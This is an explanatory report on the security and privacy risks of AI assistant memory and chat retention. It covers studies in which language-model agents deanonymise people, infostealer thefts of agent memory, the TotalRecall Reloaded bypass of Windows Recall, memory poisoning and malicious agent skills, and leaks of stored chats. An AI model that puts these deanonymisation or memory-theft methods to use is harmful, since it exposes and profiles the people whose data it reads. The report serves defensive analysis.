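Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models match separate records about the same person in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and links from the forum accounts. A model summarised what each person had revealed. An embedding search picked the 100 closest matches for each LinkedIn profile from about 89,000 forum accounts, a second model chose the likeliest, and a third checked the choice and scored its confidence. When the researchers set the cutoff so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the people. An older technique, adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

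A second experiment by Lermen and colleagues tested how the amount of text affects the result. They split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each, one from the site's largest film forum and the other from smaller ones, and tried to match the profiles. With 90% of matches correct, they matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common. A tenfold increase in overlap therefore came with a roughly 15-fold increase in success, so over this range the risk grew faster than the volume. People who post a lot may also be more recognisable in other ways, and the growth must slow as the rate approaches 100%.

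Linking is harder when account names have been removed and histories broken up. In July 2026 the European Commission told Alphabet, Google's parent company, how to anonymise the search records it must share with rival search engines. Alphabet has to remove user identifiers and the time of day, and drop queries that are unusually long or contain rare words. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined six months of real records treated this way, including 4.87 million from Ireland. Alphabet, which had proposed stricter filtering, supplied the records. The researchers could still link some separate records to one person with high confidence, and simple search patterns turned up thousands of queries in which people asked about themselves. They also warn that an attacker would have more records to link as the data builds up over years.

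*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reported a milder result for data prepared for the same law. Its testers could link only small groups of short search sessions, so identifying a person did not usually reveal a wider search history. An intruder in a memory store does not need to link sessions, because the product already stores years of activity under one account.

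A thief may be able to tell whose browsing data they have stolen even if it was stored without names, especially if there is a lot of it. Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020), in *Replication*, tested this at Mozilla with about 52,000 Firefox users who had agreed to share two separate weeks of browsing. They found that 99% of the distinct sets of websites they recorded belonged to only one user. They could recognise about half of the people who had visited 50 or more different sites, and over 80% of those who had visited 150 or more. Even when they replaced the websites with 281 general categories of interest, 97% of the distinct profiles still belonged to a single user. A derived memory of a few dozen interests may therefore identify a person about as well as the history behind it.

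The gain from extra browsing data levels off. Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, studied a month of browsing by 2,148 people in Germany and found that a person's four most-visited sites were enough to single out 95% of them. Using the top 15 sites, the researchers could recognise 65% of people in a separate stretch of data after two hours of browsing and 76% after four. After six hours, each further hour added only about two points. Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing*, used the same German data and matched single bursts of browsing to the right user 89.8% of the time. They call this an upper bound because they split the sessions at random, so test data could come from moments close to the training data. The model also received each user's demographic details,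 so the figure reflects more than browsing behaviour.

On this evidence, a few days of browsing history reveal most of what is needed to recognise someone, so keeping three years of it adds little to that risk. Thieves often know whose data they have anyway, since someone who copies a folder from a laptop usually knows whose laptop it is, and chat accounts come with an email address. The risk of being recognised matters more for data that a provider has stored without names, and for the friends, patients and colleagues whom users describe without naming.

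As a store grows, a thief who has identified someone can learn more about them, including things they never stated. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating model agents that Yuntao Du and colleagues built to infer personal attributes from pseudonymous posts. It was right about 85% to 92% of the time. An attacker who sends threatening emails to thousands of people can tolerate that error rate, but the errors do additional harm to the people wrongly described.

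Until recently, the time needed to read stored data protected people whose file was one among thousands. At ten seconds an item, a person would need about 124 hours to read the 44,600 items in the three-year example, and a thief with 10,000 such files would never get through them. Language models remove most of that work. Lermen and colleagues gave agents with web access summaries of 338 Hacker News users, with identifying details removed, and asked for their real names. The agents named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had linked their real identities to their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide.

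A smaller test by the same researchers used data more like stolen chats. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts in which 125 scientists talked to an AI interviewer about their use of AI. The agent proposed 11 names from the 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names to be correct, though they had no certain way of checking.

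Neither experiment used stolen data, but criminals have begun using models to search the computers they break into. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that looks for the owner's AI tools on an infected machine and runs prepared prompts through them to find configuration files. Kutscher adds that the great majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. So far, the evidence shows more about how models help thieves use stolen data than about how they help thieves get it.

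### Old records in ordinary breaches

The best evidence that a store's age makes a breach larger comes from customer databases. In March 2023 hackers stole about 14 million records of customers in Australia and New Zealand from Latitude Financial, a consumer lender. A media release from Australia's Minister for Home Affairs, *Latitude Financial* (2023), lists 7.9 million driver's licences, 53,000 passport numbers and 6.1 million further records dating back to at least 2005.

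Most of the roughly 14 million records stolen from Latitude Financial were old. iTnews' *Latitude Financial breach passes 14 million records*, which draws on the company's update to the stock exchange, reports that customers had supplied about 3.2 million of the 7.9 million stolen licences in the previous ten years, which leaves 4.7 million older ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Latitude Financial Admits Breach Impacted Millions* reports that 94% of the 6.1 million other stolen records came from before 2013. In total, about 10.4 million records were more than ten years old, so even a ten-year retention limit would have cut the theft by roughly three-quarters.

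New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner heard from former customers of the lender Latitude who had taken out a loan for a fridge about 15 years earlier and were now having part of their identity held to ransom. The deputy commissioner, Liz MacPherson, asked why Latitude had held their information for so long. Her office and its Australian counterpart, the OAIC, opened a joint investigation, the first of its kind between the two countries. It would cover whether Latitude had taken reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify information it no longer needed (OAIC, 2023). Latitude could not have deleted everything on the day a loan ended, because lenders have legal reasons to keep some records for years.

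A more recent case involves health records, which are closer to what people tell an AI assistant. In December 2025 hackers copied documents belonging to about 100,000 patients from Manage My Health, a New Zealand website where patients see their medical records. The Privacy Commissioner's final report found that the company had waited two years before asking inactive users whether they still wanted their accounts, and had imported hospital records for people who had no account (News Wire, *Manage My Health breached privacy rules, final report finds*, 2026). A release from the Privacy Commissioner, *Final report into Manage My Health inquiry a wake-up call for agencies* (2026), sets the general expectation at 12 months of inactivity. Many people tell an AI assistant a good deal and then switch to a rival, so dormant accounts are likely to be a problem there too.

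### Stale data, partial thefts and passwords

Stored data loses value to an intruder as it ages. Last year's dinner plans are useless, driver's licence numbers eventually expire, and people move house. If the average item loses half its value every 90 days, the three-year store of 44,600 items is worth about as much as 6,000 fresh ones, the 30-day store about 1,870, and the two-day store 880. This weakens the case against long retention, because a breach of the three-year store then does seven times as much damage as a breach of the two-day store, instead of 50 times.

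Some stored data stays dangerous as it ages, though. Infosecurity Magazine points out that many of the oldest Latitude records would still be valid, because they held names, addresses, telephone numbers and dates of birth, and a date of birth never changes. The most sensitive details in a memory store also tend to stay harmful. A diagnosis, a bankruptcy or an estrangement from a parent can embarrass someone decades later, and assistants in the FORGETMENOT audit retained all of these. Deleting by age alone therefore removes a lot of worthless material and a small amount that would have stayed dangerous.

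Many breaches also expose only part of a store. The Manage My Health hackers, for example, got documents from one module of the site. If an intruder gets a random tenth of the items, every total in the table shrinks by the same factor, so the comparison between retention periods doesn't change. The comparison does change when the part isn't random. A fault that exposes only the latest conversation does the same harm whether the provider keeps chats for a month or for ten years. An intruder who can search before copying gains more from a larger store, because the most valuable tenth of three years of items is more valuable than the most valuable tenth of a month's.

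Counting the items in a store gives a poor estimate of the damage from a breach, because one item can outweigh all the rest. Kutscher reports that attackers in 2025 collected long-lived access tokens and session cookies, pieces of data that let software act as a logged-in user, and used keys stolen from software suppliers to get into those suppliers' customers. A single key of that kind in a chat log could do more harm than years of conversation about recipes and holidays.

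Longer retention raises the chance that a breach exposes a working password or key. If one item in 10,000 contains one, the chance that a breach of *n* items exposes at least one is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That comes to about 8% for 880 items, 18% for 2,000 and 99% for 44,600. The last figure is too high in practice because people change passwords and companies cancel old keys, so older secrets are less likely to work. Removing secrets before the tool saves anything, as OpenAI's Codex tries to do with its memories, lowers the risk at every retention period and can catch recently pasted passwords that a deletion rule would not yet have removed.

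## Memory kept on the user's own computer

An infostealer can take any file it has permission to read, so the safety of a memory store on a laptop depends on how the laptop controls which programs can read which files. A store on a provider's servers faces different attackers. Moving it to the user's computer removes some risks but makes others worse if the files are left unprotected.

### What local storage prevents

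A breach of the provider cannot expose memory files stored only on users' own computers. To steal those files, an attacker has to break into each computer separately, whereas one intrusion at a company can expose millions of people's chats.

Local storage also limits what the company can do with the data later. Screenpipe, which sells a program that records the screen and keeps the recordings on the user's machine, makes this argument in *Personal AI Memory in 2026*. Its example is Limitless, a maker of AI recording devices that had won customers with its privacy promises. After Meta bought Limitless in December 2025, those promises depended on Meta's policy. Screenpipe has an interest in the argument, but the argument holds even if Meta keeps every promise. A new owner can quickly rewrite a privacy policy, but it would have to ship an update that uploads users' files to get them from their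 laptops.

Local storage also limits some legal demands, because a court order or police request served on the provider can produce only what the provider has. The police can still seize the laptop, or a court can order its owner to hand over the files, but the owner will at least know about it.

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) lists faster responses, battery savings on heavy AI tasks and offline use as benefits of running AI models on the PC. Recall, Microsoft's searchable record of the screen, does all its capturing, reading and indexing on the PC, and Microsoft states that Recall shares none of this data with the company or anyone else.

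Computer History is less strictly local, because OpenAI does the summarising on its servers and keeps whatever the law requires. The terms for its predecessor, Chronicle, also let OpenAI train models on memories that entered a Codex session if the user's settings allowed it. Data that has left the laptop can therefore still be exposed in a breach of the provider, reused, or obtained through legal demands.

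### Why disk encryption does not help while the user is logged in

Macs offer disk encryption through FileVault, and Windows offers it through BitLocker. Both encrypt the drive with a key that the computer obtains when it starts up or the user logs in. The operating system then keeps the key available until the machine shuts down. When a program requests a file, the system checks whether the program has permission to open it, then decrypts the data and returns readable text. It does this for an infostealer just as it does for a word processor, because the encryption plays no part in deciding which programs may read the file.

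Disk encryption protects against people who have the drive but not the running computer, such as a thief with a switched-off laptop or the buyer of a discarded disk. To keep other people out, Kaspersky recommends that Computer History users turn on FileVault disk encryption, set a strong password and have the Mac lock as soon as it goes to sleep. It recommends security software to protect against infostealers.

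Desktop computers have traditionally granted file access by user account rather than by program, so any program the user runs can open nearly any file the user owns. On phones, each app has a private area that other apps cannot enter, and Apple has moved the Mac partway towards that model. According to Neowin, macOS has since version 10.14 (2018) required programs to get the user's explicit permission before reading private data such as contacts, photos, mail or the protected areas of other apps.

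macOS can require a program to get permission before reading another app's data, but only if developers store that data in a protected area. In July 2024, 9to5Mac (2024) reported that the developer Pedro Vieito had found the ChatGPT app for Mac saving every conversation as plain text outside this area, where any program on the Mac could read it without a permission prompt. FileVault, which encrypts the disk, would not have prevented this. After the article appeared, OpenAI released a version that encrypts the stored chats.

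### Recall before and after the redesign

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, recognises the text in it and lets the user search the results in ordinary language. Voss's *The Screenshot Diary* recounts that Microsoft originally planned to turn Recall on for everyone and to keep its database mostly in readable form. Any process running under the user's account could open the database.

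Security researchers extracted data from preview versions of Windows Recall before its launch. Zurich-based Alexander Hagenah released a demonstration tool called TotalRecall, which extracted the database and displayed its contents. Kevin Beaumont ran ready-made infostealers against the same version. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, the infostealers got data out before Microsoft's own antivirus program caught them. An attacker could have taken weeks or months of activity at once, depending on how long the user had been running Recall.

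By 7 June 2024 Microsoft was redesigning Recall to be off by default, with new encryption, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024). Microsoft then withdrew Recall from the June launch and released the redesigned version on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025.

The redesign depends on an enclave, a part of the computer's memory that other software cannot read. In Recall's case a thin layer of software beneath Windows walls off the area, and neither an administrator nor the core of Windows itself can look inside. According to Microsoft's 2024 description, a screenshot now passes through these stages:

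1. Recall captures the screen and encrypts the snapshot with a key of its own. It also encrypts the embeddings it makes for searching.
2. A security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) ties the keys to that particular computer, and Windows ties them to that particular user. Only code inside the enclave can use them.
3. When the user wants to search, Windows asks for a face or fingerprint through its sign-in system, Windows Hello. A PIN also works once the user has set Recall up.
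4. The enclave runs the search, decrypts the matching snapshots and passes them to the program that draws the timeline on the screen.
5. The permission runs out after a while, and the enclave limits how fast requests can follow one another.

This is a large improvement, because someone who copies the database or takes the disk out of the laptop can't read the data, and neither can other people with accounts on the same PC. A filter, on by default, also tries to keep passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers out of the snapshots, but it works only partly. The BL:UF describes a test by The Register in August 2025 in which Recall left out a bank account's number but saved the screens that showed its balance and deposits.

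### TotalRecall Reloaded

A person cannot read an encrypted screenshot, so at the fourth stage the data has to leave the enclave in readable form. It goes to an ordinary program running under the user's account. Hagenah's second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, published in April 2026, targets this transfer.

According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, the program that draws the timeline lacks the isolation and the checks on outside code that would protect it from other programs in the same account. TotalRecall Reloaded needs no administrator rights. It runs unnoticed until the user unlocks Recall, then collects the decrypted screenshots, recognised text and other details. Hagenah did not break the encryption or the enclave, and praises both.

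TotalRecall Reloaded could reach older recordings as well as new ones and could go on collecting after the user had closed Recall, according to an Ars Technica account quoted in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*. The tool could also do a few things without a Windows Hello check, including fetching the latest screenshot and deleting the whole database. According to The BL:UF, Beaumont tried the technique and confirmed that it worked, and no antivirus or monitoring software raised an alert.

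Hagenah had reported the problem, with source code, to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for security, said in a statement that the tool did not bypass a security boundary or gain unauthorised access to data. He added that the time limit on each unlocking and the limits on repeated requests contain the damage, as reported in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*.

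A security boundary, in this sense, is a separation that the system is meant to enforce. The main one in Windows is between accounts, and another is between ordinary users and administrators. Neither separates two programs in the same account, so on Microsoft's reading TotalRecall Reloaded does not cross a boundary. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with Microsoft, arguing that Recall protects data as Microsoft said it would, that the data never leaves the PC, and that people who dislike the idea can leave it off. Microsoft also disclosed in 2024 that the display program runs outside the enclave and that the design treats it as "untrusted".

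Hagenah answered that the vault is real but "the trust boundary ends too early", and that malware gaining access when a user unlocks the vault is exactly what the design was supposed to restrict. According to TechSpot, he also said his tool can get around the time limits by sending repeated requests.

Hagenah has the stronger argument, though it is narrower than the headlines suggested. The original database was already closed to other users, so Microsoft would hardly have needed an enclave if the user account were the only boundary that mattered. The 2024 description said the enclave was meant to resist malware on the machine. It also said that only information the user requests while actively using Recall leaves the enclave, and that snapshots become available only after a Windows Hello check. A tool that collects old snapshots after the user has closed the window, and fetches the latest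 one with no check, contradicts both statements. iTnews lists the findings that need no authentication separately from the report Microsoft reviewed, so Microsoft's verdict may not cover them.

Recall has to show snapshots to the user, so no redesign could hide what is on the screen from every program in the account. Microsoft could still harden the display program against interference and make the enclave release only what each search requires. Malware would then have access to the snapshots the user opened that day rather than the whole archive.

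GeekWire (2026) reports that criminals have written malware that steals Recall's screenshots, but it identifies no victim. By its figures, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run Recall, so criminals may not hurry to target it. The University of Pennsylvania's information security office urged its administrators to disable Recall in April 2025, a year before the new tool appeared.

Anyone who knows a user's PIN can open Recall on that user's PC without any special tool. Recall asks for a face, a fingerprint or a PIN even when the PC is unlocked, but partners, parents and colleagues often know each other's PINs. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* lists this as one of two dangerous cases, along with remote attacks through flaws in Windows. It also notes that photographs meant to be viewed once are saved if even one participant in the conversation runs Recall. The messaging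 app Signal and the browser Brave now block Recall's snapshots, according to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*.

### The OpenClaw theft

The agent memory that criminals are known to have taken came from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can work with the user's files, messages and accounts. OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, keeps its memory and access keys in plain files rather than in a vault.

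Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, warned in *ClawdBot* (26 January 2026) that an agent of this kind is a "honey pot" for common malware, because any process running as the user could often read its files. The company granted that such an agent offers privacy from big technology firms. The article's sample memory file, which includes a VPN password, was a reconstruction of what such a file might hold, not a stolen file.

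In February Hudson Rock reported a real case. An infostealer on one person's computer had copied the files of an OpenClaw installation:

- The main settings file held the owner's email address, the location of the agent's working folder and a token for the gateway, the part of OpenClaw through which other programs talk to the agent. With the token a thief could pose as the owner's software. Connecting to the agent from outside would also require the gateway to be reachable from the internet.
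- Another file held the private key with which the owner's device proves its identity.
- The last group was the memory itself, along with a file called soul.md that sets out how the agent should behave.

Hudson Rock calls the stolen files a mirror of the victim's life, but it published no extract from the memory files. It inferred that they "likely" held daily logs, private messages and calendar entries, partly because the agent's instructions in soul.md were to be bold in reading and organising things. The inference is reasonable, since OpenClaw users commonly give the agent that sort of access, but nobody outside Hudson Rock can check what this victim lost. The company also sells protection against infostealers, and it based its claim of a "significant milestone" on a single infection.

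The infostealer had no component written for OpenClaw. It searched broadly for sensitive file types and certain folder names, and Hudson Rock gives OpenClaw's own folder as an example of such a name. Somebody may therefore have added that name to a list, which takes far less effort than writing new code. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have been able to buy since 2018. According to Hudson Rock's January article, Vidar's operators can change the list of files it looks for without sending out a new version. Hudson Rock expects malware developers to write dedicated components for AI agents, as they did for Chrome and Telegram.

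Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* mentions OpenClaw's insecure default settings, which had already worried security specialists. A thief who takes memory and keys from the same folder learns whom the victim deals with and may be able to write to them as the victim. A thief who can also change the files can plant false facts in the agent's memory, and the agent will go on using them.

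Add-ons give attackers a second way to reach the memory files. OpenClaw users can install skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach the agent new tasks. VirusTotal (2026), a service that scans files for malware, had analysed more than 3,016 skills by early February and found malicious characteristics in hundreds. Many of these were careless rather than deliberately harmful, with excessive permissions or passwords written into the code. Any skill runs with the agent's own access, so it can read those files even if other programs cannot.

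### The text files of Computer History

Computer History leaves plain-text summaries on the Mac, where they are exposed in much the same way as OpenClaw's memory. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* reports that OpenAI warns users of this. OpenAI fixed the same problem for stored chats in 2024, but in Computer History it protects only the raw events, not the more useful summaries.

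One likely reason is that plain files are convenient. Codex can search them, and the user can open, correct or delete them with any text editor. This openness is valuable because most assistants show little of what they keep. But the app could offer the same access while keeping the files in a protected area, since its settings already let users browse and delete entries.

Unlike the OpenClaw files, the summaries should contain no keys. Kaspersky notes that they hold no passwords or card numbers, though they contain enough detail for someone to write a convincing urgent message from the victim's boss. It also notes that infostealers for the Mac have multiplied in the past two years and that their makers quickly add new kinds of files to steal. A curious relative or colleague who finds the Mac unlocked could read the summaries in about five minutes without a PIN.

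| Store | Contents | Protection of the files | Who can read it while the user is logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 2024 preview | Screenshots and their text | Almost none | Any program in the account |
| Recall since April 2025 | Screenshots, their text and embeddings | Encrypted, with keys held by the TPM and enclave | The user after Windows Hello, and malware that waits for that moment |
| ChatGPT for Mac before the July 2024 fix | All conversations | None | Any program on the Mac |
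| Computer History, raw events | Clicks, typing and on-screen text | The app's own protected area | ChatGPT and programs the user has allowed |
| Computer History, summaries | An account of about every ten minutes | None | Any program in the account |
| OpenClaw | Memory files, tokens and a private key | None | Most programs in the account, and the agent's add-ons |

### Browser extensions that collect chats

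Chats stored on a server can still be exposed through the user's computer, because the user reads them there. A browser extension, a small add-on program, can often see everything on the pages a person opens.

In 2026 Microsoft's security researchers analysed a group of browser extensions that imitated legitimate AI assistants. The extensions were available in Google's Chrome Web Store, which Microsoft Edge users can also install from. They reportedly had about 900,000 installs, and Microsoft found them active in more than 20,000 organisations. The number of people affected could be somewhat lower than the number of installs, since one person can install an extension on several computers. Nobody knows how many users entered sensitive information.

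The extensions recorded nearly every address the user visited, including pages on company intranets, and parts of conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. They regularly sent this data to the operators' servers and then cleared their local copies, which left investigators little to find. Users could switch the collection off, but the next update switched it back on. Microsoft also saw AI-driven browsers install the extensions without the user's explicit approval, apparently because the names and descriptions were convincing.

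Neither an enclave on the laptop nor a secure data centre stops an extension like this, because it reads the page after the browser has decrypted it. Short retention also helps little, since the loss depends on how long the extension stays installed. Microsoft advises companies to restrict which extensions their staff may install. People at home can check their extensions and remove any they don't recognise.

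### What the local defences are worth

A rough calculation shows when local storage is the safer choice. Let *q* be the chance in a given year that a breach of the provider exposes a user's store, and *m* the chance that an infostealer infects that user's computer. Let *f* be the share of infections in which the thief gets a store kept on the computer. Some infections also expose a store kept on a server, because the thief takes a session token and logs in as the user, and *s* is the share in which that happens. For small probabilities the yearly risk is about

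server storage: *q* + *s* × *m*

local storage: *f* × *m*

Suppose, with invented values, that *q* is 0.5%, *m* is 2% and *s* is 0.3. If the local store consists of plain files, *f* might be 0.9, which makes the yearly risk 1.8% on the laptop and 1.1% on the server. Local storage is safer once *f* falls below 0.55, and at 0.2 its risk is 0.4%. Someone who rarely installs anything and works on a well-kept machine has a low *m* and may do better with even unprotected local files. For everyone else, the benefit depends on how much the product's defences lower *f*.

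Encryption tied to the hardware greatly reduces the risk from the most common thieves. The infostealer in the OpenClaw case copied files, but a copied Recall database is useless on another computer. To get anything substantial, malware has to remain on the computer until the owner unlocks Recall, which some owners may do only once a month. The protection is weaker for an assistant that uses its memory all day. Computer History adds summaries to conversations whenever they seem useful. If every prompt required unlocking the memory, users would either face constant fingerprint checks or leave it unlocked all day.

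Per-application access suits that kind of assistant better, because the assistant can read its store at any time while other programs can't. Its weakness is that the user has to judge the permission requests. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that criminals offered fake downloads of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within 24 hours of its source code leaking in spring 2026. The downloads installed Vidar. Someone who believes they are installing an AI tool will probably grant the access it requests.

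More programs will also request legitimate access. Microsoft is testing a memory app for Windows 11, code-named Project Pantheon, that saves only items the user picks. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) reports that the test version can open its contents to outside AI tools such as Claude and the programming tool Cursor. Microsoft has reportedly considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app, but has confirmed none of them for a public release. If it leaves out the separate permissions, the safety of the store will depend on the least secure connected tool.

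Short local retention is the only one of these defences that still works after the others have failed. It reduces what each theft yields, though it does not lower *f*. If Computer History deleted its summaries after 30 days, a thief would find about 1,000 files at the rate worked out earlier, instead of 12,000 after a year. Recall already lets users set how long it keeps snapshots, and since TotalRecall Reloaded could reach old recordings, that setting determines how far back a thief can see. Backups can undo the benefit, because an external drive may keep copies long after the tool has deleted the originals.

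The BL:UF warns that companies sell or recycle computers without checking for a Recall archive, and that the usual certificates of data destruction do not show that anyone wiped the archive. The TPM makes a disk unreadable once it is removed from the machine, so the main risk is a PC passed on intact, with the old account still on it and a PIN that a colleague might remember.

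## Memory kept by providers and their suppliers

A conversation with a cloud assistant usually leaves copies in several places, and an intruder needs to reach only one of them. Suppose a user mentions a recent epilepsy diagnosis and asks whether they can still drive. The provider and its suppliers may soon have the diagnosis in eight places:

- the application database, which lets the chat reappear on all the user's devices
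- a derived memory, such as "has epilepsy"
- the search index, as words or as an embedding
- the logs in which engineers record requests so that they can trace faults
- the backups from which the provider would restore the database after a failure
- the systems of another company, if the provider rents its model instead of running its own
- the systems of analytics suppliers whose scripts run on the chat page
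- connected apps, if the assistant adds a neurology appointment to the user's calendar.

Each copy has its own passwords, settings and staff. If each had a 0.5% chance of exposure in a given year and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one exposure would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁸ ≈ 3.9%

Deleting the chat only from the application database would lower the probability of exposure to just 3.4%. In practice the risks overlap, because one stolen administrator password may open several stores. This makes an exposure somewhat less likely than the formula gives, but worse when it happens. Logs and backups also tend to outlast a deleted chat, and a legal hold can preserve any of the copies for even longer.

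### Chat stores left open to the internet

302.ai sells access to other companies' AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left a file storage bucket on Microsoft's Azure cloud service open to the public. The bucket contained 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026).

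Images, video and audio made up about 98% of that volume, but the most revealing material was in the small remainder. More than 144,000 chat logs recorded the user's prompts, the replies, the model and the time, and some included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. About 26,000 ZIP archives contained summaries of conversations and the files users had attached. Some of the logs came from a sex doll maker's customer-support chatbot, and its customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.

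Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not confirm the cause. The company took the data offline after the researchers contacted it. The researchers found no evidence of a malicious download, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders cannot normally see the access records that would show one. Shorter retention would probably have reduced the exposure, because an intermediary has little use for most of these files after delivering them. How much it would have helped depends on the age of the files, which Tech Times UK does not state.

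A larger exposure involved Chat & Ask AI, a phone app from the developer Codeway that also relies on other companies' models. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher known as Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He analysed a sample of 60,000 users and a million messages. The users' files contained complete chat histories with timestamps, the name each user had given the chatbot and their chosen settings.

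A faulty setup of Firebase, a Google service that lets a phone app read a database directly, caused the leak. The developer writes rules that set who may read which record. These rules should check that the person asking owns the record. Checking only that the person has signed in protects very little, because anyone can create an account. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes such errors as well known and preventable, and says the exposed data included records from Codeway's other apps.

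Harry told Codeway about the flaw on 20 January 2026, and the company reportedly fixed all its apps within hours. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* warns that the database may have been open for a long time before that. Harry also scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103 of them.

The app kept whole histories, so a retention limit would have helped. Users sent only about 12 messages each on average, which suggests that many tried the app briefly and left. A 30-day limit would have removed all of their messages except those from the last month.

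The Chinese AI company DeepSeek exposed more than a million lines of logs in January 2025 through a database with no password. Nolan (2025) reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* that the cloud-security firm Wiz had found the data. The logs included plain-text chat messages and API keys, which let software use a service, according to WizCase's *DeepSeek Data Breach*. Wiz dated the earliest entries to 6 January, about three weeks before it published its findings, and DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

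Deleting the logs after two days would have shortened the period they covered by up to nine-tenths. It would have removed a smaller share of the messages, because DeepSeek's popularity surged in late January, so many of the entries were probably recent. The exposed keys would have worked until DeepSeek cancelled them, however old the entries were.

Short retention gave much less protection to users of Vyro AI, a Pakistan-based developer. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025) reports that Cybernews found an open server with 116 gigabytes of logs from the company's apps ImagineArt, Chatly and Chatbotx. The logs contained what users had typed and tokens that could give access to their accounts. The server held only a few days of logs at a time, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*,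 but new entries kept arriving. Search engines for internet-connected devices had listed the server since February 2025, so attackers had months to find it, according to Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025).

An exposure like this has the same effect as an attacker going undetected for months, so a shorter retention limit would have helped little. Somebody who copied the Vyro logs every day for 150 days would have had about 155 days of activity with a five-day limit, and 151 with a one-day limit. Not logging what users typed, or checking for open servers every week, would have protected users far better.

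| Service | Cause | Exposed data | Age of the data | Effect of shorter retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302.ai, 2026 | Public storage bucket | 17.6 million files, including 144,000 chat logs | Not stated | Probably large |
| Chat & Ask AI, 2026 | Firebase rules that let in anyone with an account | 300 million messages | Users' complete histories | Large, especially for people who had left |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Log database without a password | Over a million log lines | About three weeks | Moderate for chats, none for working keys |
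| Vyro AI, 2025 | Log server without a password | 116 GB of live logs | A few days, constantly renewed | Small |

Similar mistakes have affected more intimate products. Bondu, a maker of AI toys, left more than 50,000 children's chat logs open to anyone with a Gmail account before fixing the flaw, according to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). The companion apps Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat exposed messages, more than 600,000 images and videos, and data on over 400,000 users, according to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*. The records included purchases, and some users had spent thousands of dollars. The data leaked from a server that passed messages between parts of the system, which few users would think of as storage.

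*Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (Fowler, 2026) describes three open databases of chats and call recordings from an AI assistant that handled scheduling and customer support. An AI company can therefore hold data on people who phoned a shop but never opened an AI app.

We can learn little from these cases about how often large providers lose chats. Researchers find open databases by scanning for them, and small developers make this kind of mistake where a scan can find it. A scan would not detect a spy who had stolen an engineer's password at a large company.

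### Prompts read by suppliers

Many AI products send each prompt through other companies. A router such as OpenRouter passes each request to one of many hosting providers, which run models on their own machines. Some of these providers offer Zero Data Retention, a setting under which they promise not to store the prompt.

Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos tested this chain by sending out about two million prompts with planted secrets. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), by the firm's chief research officer, HD Moore, reports three breaches at providers, stolen prompts and ignored Zero Data Retention settings. Each prompt carried its own web links and login details, including working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these secrets, and each appeared in only one prompt. Dragos could therefore tell from any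 attempt to use one which prompt someone had read and which provider, model and privacy setting it had gone through.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the most serious case, which involved about 200 Amazon keys. Dragos had sent each key once, to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems.

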